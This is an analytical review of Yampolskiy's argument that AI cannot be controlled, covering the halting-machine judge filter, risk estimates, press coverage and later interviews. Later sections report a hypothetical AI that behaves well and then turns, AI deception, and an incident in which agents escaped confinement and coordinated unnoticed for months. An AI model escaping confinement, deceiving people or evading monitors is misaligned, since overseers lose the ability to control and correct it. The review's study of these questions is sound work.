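Conference attendance now looks like a poor guide to who will build the first AGI. A few companies with very large computing budgets train the most capable models, so their priorities matter far more than the average attendee's. Developers also do a good deal of safety work on these models, such as training them on human preferences, having them criticise their own answers against written principles, and adding filters that block harmful outputs. If this counts as building AI "with safety in mind", the 9%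 figure is much too low.

But Russell's reply requires well-intentioned designers to also understand the system well enough to show why it is safe, and by that standard 9% may be too high. Russell excluded methods that guarantee people won't understand the result, such as brain emulation and simulated evolution. The leading models came from neither, but training a large neural network also produces a system whose inner workings nobody wrote, which supports Yampolskiy's worry more than it supports his arithmetic.

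### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues take up the idea of designing for safety in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They assume that there is already a "judge", a program that takes an AI's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no program can check every possible AI against the judge, but engineers can start with components proved safe and combine them in ways proved to preserve safety.

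Their simplest design is a filter. A judge checks each output the AI produces, and if the judge rejects it, the system substitutes a stock answer that the judge accepts. Every output that leaves the system is therefore acceptable to the judge, no matter what happens inside the AI. The AI has to halt, because the judge can't check an output that never arrives.

The paper's title overstates its result. Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, meaning that a program could in principle determine whether the AI is aligned. This is true of their main example, a neural network with inputs of a fixed size, because a checker could try every input, but it isn't true of halting machines in general. For example, a program could take a number n, run some other program for n steps, and print "harm" if the other program has stopped by then. It would halt on every input,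 but anyone who could tell whether it ever prints "harm" could solve the halting problem. The checker therefore needs a limit on the inputs as well.

Even with a limit, checking every input would usually take far too long. At eight bits per character, there are 2³²⁰ possible 40-character prompts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that "decidable" doesn't mean "practical", and that an AI guaranteed to halt may still be misaligned. They also warn that running a model in a loop, as AI agents do, can break the guarantee. Stopping the agent after a fixed number of steps would restore it, but a judge that sees one output at a time could still approve a series of steps that each look harmless but together cause harm.

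This is a useful answer to the claim that Rice's theorem makes safe AI impossible, and the team acknowledge that they are restating established theorems. It is much less useful as a plan for controlling a superintelligence, because somebody would still have to write the judge, and that is the same unsolved problem as specifying safety for a formal proof.

### How safe is safe enough?

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can make a superintelligence 100% safe, and that anything less is not safe enough, because over a long enough time even a small risk is likely to end in catastrophe. Even if the first claim is right, whether the second follows depends on how the risk changes over time.

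| Risk of catastrophe each year | Chance of none in 100 years | Chance of none in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | Almost zero |
| 0.01%, constant | 99% | 37% |
| 1% in the first year, halving every year | 98% | 98% |

Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, but if the yearly risk falls fast enough, the total risk stays small. In the last row, the yearly risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which never add up to more than 2%.

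Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on what an impossibility proof would need to show, which is close to this distinction. One way would be to show that a self-modifying AI can't keep its goals stable with "bounded low cumulative failure probability". Yampolskiy doesn't show that, but he gives reasons to doubt that the risk would fall: every safety patch can introduce new weaknesses, and a system that rewrites itself can introduce new bugs. On the other hand, a system that had behaved well might help people check its successors. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

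The stakes justify a very strict standard. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. But no option could meet a standard of zero risk, not even never building superintelligence, because humanity faces other dangers that AI might reduce. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that impossibility theorems rule out perfect guarantees but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and they leave open how strong a guarantee would be enough.

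In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use the halting problem to prove that full control and perfect alignment are impossible, under certain assumptions about how general the systems are. They still expect "some degree of soft controllability" from a mixture of AI agents with different goals that keep one another in check. To explore this, they had language models debate ten ethical topics while some participants argued for subversive positions. Openly available models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. The experiment provides evidence about how easily models influence each other, but only weak evidence that a mixture of them would be safe.

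### From "no proof" to "no such design"

*There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of the book, moves from the claim in its title to a much stronger one. It quotes Yampolskiy on a safe design for superintelligence: "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist". The preprint does the same. Near the beginning, Yampolskiy writes that nobody currently knows with any confidence whether the control problem is solvable, and by the end he concludes that it isn't. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular essay in Daily Philosophy, he goes further and writes that "no version of human control over AI is achievable".

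The proof and the borrowed theorems don't justify the stronger claim, and researchers' failure to solve the problem so far adds little support. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures are weak evidence of impossibility unless they lead to a proof. Yampolskiy's point about the burden of proof doesn't justify the claim either. A lack of evidence that superintelligence would be safe can be a reason not to build it, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

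### What the book recommends

According to the publisher's announcement, Yampolskiy wants AI systems to have "undo" options and to be limitable, transparent, and easy to understand in human language. He suggests classifying all AI as controllable or uncontrollable, and he would consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on some AI technology. The preprint also recommends building collections of powerful but narrow systems instead of a single general one, which would sacrifice some capability for safety.

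The undo option would be most useful early on. Brcic and Yampolskiy support it and want AI systems to stay receptive to information from people. But it could not reverse an extinction. Once a superintelligence could resist being switched off, the undo option would itself be a method of controlling it, and Yampolskiy expects all such methods to fail eventually.

The case for moratoriums and bans depends much less on his impossibility claims, because a government could reasonably pause a technology that nobody had yet shown to be safe. Such measures also address a problem that a safe design would not solve. Yampolskiy quotes Dustin Juliano's argument that even if somebody built a provably safe AI, somebody else could copy it, remove the safety features and distribute the result. A ban would have to cover these copies too, and would be hard to enforce if the AI ran on ordinary computers.

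Yampolskiy also calls for more people and funding for safety research because, he writes, "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with his statement that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake.

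## Reviews, press coverage and the author's later interviews

Much of the early news coverage drew on a press release, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, issued in February 2024 by Taylor & Francis, the group that owns CRC Press. The science news site SciTechDaily reprinted it on 11 February as *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), under Taylor & Francis's byline.

The press release opens with a warning that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it, and closes with Yampolskiy's claim that people can make AI safer in proportion to their effort. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to superintelligence and the second to weaker systems, but the release uses "AI" for both.

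Newspapers mostly led with the first message. The Independent's *There is no evidence that AI can be controlled, expert says*, from 12 February, quotes Yampolskiy's prepared statements but no outside expert. It also reports that people probably can't fully control "any AI". This goes further than the book, since Yampolskiy accepts that simple programs can be controlled.

Courthouse News began with an even broader demand, that the whole world stop developing AI, but its reporter also questioned Yampolskiy by email. Asked how a lack of control would lead to catastrophe, he replied that catastrophe was not guaranteed "but very likely", because most non-human agents would not share human values by default and would change the world in ways that people could not survive. His claim about how such agents would behave is an extra premise, because the impossibility theorems concern what people can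 guarantee about a system and don't establish what an unguaranteed system would want.

Yampolskiy sounded more hopeful in Newsweek, which updated its story on 14 February with his comments. He defined an uncontrollable AI as one that acts against human intentions, can't be overridden or shut down, and could cause harm. One of his examples was a system that saves energy by cutting off essential services. This definition is narrower than the book's idea of lost control, which also covers a benevolent AI that nobody wants to switch off. He added that with careful planning and global cooperation "we can steer AI development" towards the benefits, although the article also quotes him as saying that no safe design for superintelligence exists.

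All three outlets quoted Yampolskiy's line about "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". Elsewhere in the release, he makes clear that the event is the arrival of superintelligence. He describes the catastrophe only as a possibility, though a hurried reader could miss the difference.

### Endorsements and reviews

The publisher's page for Yampolskiy's book has three endorsements. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-wrote the proposal for provably safe AI, calls the book captivating and asks whether humanity should rush to build a species it can "neither understand nor control". James Barrat, author of an earlier book about the dangers of AI, praises its clear and sometimes wry prose. The philosopher Marcus Arvan calls it a must-read, but he describes AI as "likely to become uncontrollable", a weaker claim than Yampolskiy's. These endorsements are promotional,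 and none of the three men assesses whether the proofs work.

The book has few independent reviews, and none seem to have appeared in academic journals or magazines. The most detailed criticism, such as the LessWrong discussion of the middle types of control, concerns the papers the book is based on. An article in Scientific American uncritically cites the 2022 journal version of the control chapter to support its claim that "We now know there is no solution" to the control problem. Yampolskiy writes more cautiously in that paper's abstract that his evidence indicates that people cannot *fully* control advanced AI.

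Ordinary readers have been fairly positive. On Goodreads, 36 of the 47 people who rated Yampolskiy's book gave it four or five stars. One reviewer, a self-described sceptic about AI security, still considered it essential reading. Another called it "a chore that everyone should do", because the argument is important but hard to get through. The most critical reviewer complains about typos, a chapter that seems to come from a different book, and the use of "we" in a book with one author. The last two problems probably arose because the book began as separate papers. A fourth reader wanted more about the motives of the politicians and wealthy people promoting AI, which the book's theorems can't explain.

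According to the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yampolskiy presented the book's main ideas to philosophers in Moscow at a research seminar on 16 May 2025, and nine people took part in the discussion that followed. The written notice lists them but doesn't record their objections.

### The extinction estimate

In June 2024, Yampolskiy discussed the book with Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts a long-form interview podcast. In his introduction (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Lex Fridman Podcast), Fridman says that engineers who build AI put the chance of AGI killing everyone at around 1 to 20%, while Yampolskiy puts it at "99.99 and many more nines". Some accounts of the interview give Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9%, but when he mentions 99.9 in the conversation, he is describing how much assurance formal verification could provide.

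When Fridman asks him for the probability over the next hundred years, Yampolskiy doesn't give a number. He says that controlling superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. People would have to write the most complex software ever made, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more.

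Later he imagines a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions in total. If each carried the same independent risk of killing everyone, that risk could be no higher than about 1 in 4.5 × 10¹⁸ for humanity to have at least even odds of surviving the century.

This estimate treats every decision as a chance to end the world, but hardly any would be. Fridman similarly objects that there is a big leap from a system doing something unintended to a system killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replies that the damage grows in proportion to what the system can do. That is a good reason to expect worse accidents from more capable systems, but it doesn't show how often such a system would make a fatal mistake, which the estimate depends on.

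The book's argument doesn't yield a figure like 99.99% either. For AI to cause extinction, somebody has to build a superintelligence, people have to fail to control it, and it has to kill everyone. The book is mostly about the second step. Even if that step were certain and the other two each had a 90% chance, the overall probability would be 81%. For it to reach 99.99%, each step would have to be at least that likely.

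Speaking to Info-Tech, Yampolskiy supports his estimate with a shorter argument: experts and prediction markets expect superintelligence within a few years, nobody knows how to control it, and so the chance of a good outcome is close to zero. This doesn't show that uncontrolled superintelligence would cause extinction, and Yampolskiy himself has given reasons to doubt that it would, describing outcomes that many people would consider terrible but in which humans survive. He told Fridman that people might survive without being in charge, "like animals in a zoo". In April 2026 he told the hosts of the interview show Triggernometry that life as an AI's pet was one of the better outcomes and "could happen" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026).

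Yampolskiy explained the number most clearly in a September 2026 interview with Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification. Hagens asked whether he had changed his odds of 99%, and Yampolskiy answered that the figure "just represents the impossibility" of building a controlled superintelligence. He said that a person asked for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine would answer zero, and that the individual nines don't correspond to any property of a model. The show notes to the episode, *Don’t Build Gods*, also describe the 99% as an impossibility claim and not a calibrated forecast. His explanation seems to conflict with his remark to Info-Tech that "another nine has to be added" as events unfold.

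So the figure adds no evidence to the book's argument, and comparing it with the engineers' 1 to 20% is misleading if the engineers meant theirs as forecasts. The analogy with perpetual motion also makes the case look stronger than it is, because perpetual motion violates well-tested laws of physics. No comparable law rules out controlling a superintelligence, and the book's theorems fall well short of one. A month after the Fridman interview, Yampolskiy's university summarised his view more cautiously in UofL News, as a "high probability" that such a system "could do immense harm".

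### Fridman's other objections

Fridman doubted that danger would arrive without warning. He argued that AI improves step by step, so engineers who study one model can anticipate what harm the next might do and prepare defences. Yampolskiy replied that developers discover what a model can do only after training it. He said that if a model passed human ability two months into a nine-month training run, it would already be dangerous by the time anyone tested it. He added that testers find only the abilities they think to look for, and compared this to meeting a savant who can multiply 20-digit numbers, an ability nobody would discover without asking.

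Yampolskiy argued that even thorough tests might not help, because a system could behave well for years and then change, just as someone raised in a religious family may read new books and leave the faith. Fridman accepted that AI might deceive people, but expected that its early attempts would be clumsy and that researchers would learn from them how to prevent deception.

Fridman also said he saw no sign that the systems of 2024 had the kind of agency these scenarios require. "Not yet," Yampolskiy answered. The objection is much weaker now, because by the time of the interview with Hagens, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their confinement. Hagens called the incident the Hugging Face jailbreak, after a company that hosts AI models. Yampolskiy spoke of thousands of agents working together over four months, while the show notes mention seven hundred coordinating on an unsanctioned message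 board. The incident fits Fridman's expectation that smaller failures would come before any catastrophe, but Yampolskiy stressed that nobody had noticed it for months, which made it less useful as a warning.

Fridman thought that a dramatic but limited accident would wake everybody up. Yampolskiy expected accidents to work like vaccines, making society slightly ill and then more tolerant of the next one. He said that if an accident killed 12 people, others would point out that smoking kills far more and carry on. In 2026 he found it "a bit annoying" that the escape had not scared developers into stopping, but he was encouraged that the US government had suspended two frontier models and that about 1,200 workers at leading AI companies had asked the government for help in slowing down. These examples suggest that people are less complacent than he had feared, though neither shows that accidents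 change policy.

### From funding research to a permanent ban

Fridman's most general objection was that AI safety looked like an engineering problem, and people have solved many of those. Yampolskiy answered that ten times the computing power produces a better model, but giving a safety organisation ten times the money would not produce ten times the safety. Four months earlier, however, the press release had quoted him promising that safety would improve in proportion to effort. In April 2026 he told Triggernometry that progress in safety research had stopped, and that anyone who promised to solve the problem with another million dollars was lying.

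He said that the research had produced only filters, such as lists of words and topics that a model must avoid, which leave the model itself unchanged. This is inaccurate, since training on human preferences changes the model itself, although such training is not a proven way to control superintelligence.

Yampolskiy's position on stopping development has hardened less than it might seem. He told Fridman that any pause should last, however long it took, until developers could explain everything about a system's workings, predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, control it in some form, verify it, and communicate with it unambiguously. He acknowledged that if the book was right, developers would never gain these abilities and the pause would become a permanent ban. By September 2026 he had dropped the condition and told Hagens that "A pause is not enough."

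The change still matters for anyone who doubts the impossibility arguments, because a developer who proved Yampolskiy wrong could go ahead under the earlier version but not under a permanent ban. He compared the earlier version to the rules for cars and medicines, where the burden is on manufacturers to show that their products are safe.

Yampolskiy wants narrow AI systems instead of general ones, an idea already present in the 2020 preprint that he has since made central. His favourite example is protein folding, where a specialised system made a major scientific advance and won its creators a Nobel Prize, though it cannot drive a car or play chess. He wants companies to train each tool on a single disease and leave a person to decide how to use it. This would avoid many of the problems the book describes, because testers know what a correct answer looks like and which unusual cases to check.

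But a narrow tool can still be dangerous. A system that is superhuman at designing molecules could help someone design a poison, and Yampolskiy worries about malicious users. Companies also have a strong incentive to build general systems, because he estimates the free labour would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. And it isn't obvious where narrow AI ends. Fridman considered GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to be narrow because it was a tool without agency, while Yampolskiy thought it had so many abilities that it was "well beyond narrow AI".

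A ban would also need the United States and China to agree. Konstantin Kisin, one of Triggernometry's hosts, objected that each country would fear the other was cheating, as with nuclear weapons. Yampolskiy replied that a nuclear weapon harms nobody until someone decides to use it, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, so neither side could gain by cheating. This argument works only if both governments believe that control is impossible. A government that thought it had even a modest chance of controlling the system might still race to build it, and Yampolskiy concedes that weaker AI brings a military advantage in the meantime. Enforcement could also become harder. He told Fridman that "regulation will not help" if training one day needs only a desktop computer.

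Two American proposals from late 2026 resemble positions Yampolskiy has held at different times. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). The bill, which has not become law, goes beyond the limited moratoriums and partial bans that the book suggests considering, and is closer to what Yampolskiy asks for now. OpenAI's leaders proposed a plan closer to the conditional pause he described to Fridman. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web,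 November 2026). Both that plan and the conditional pause put the burden of proof on developers, but OpenAI's leaders assume developers could sometimes meet it, while Yampolskiy expects they never will for superintelligence.
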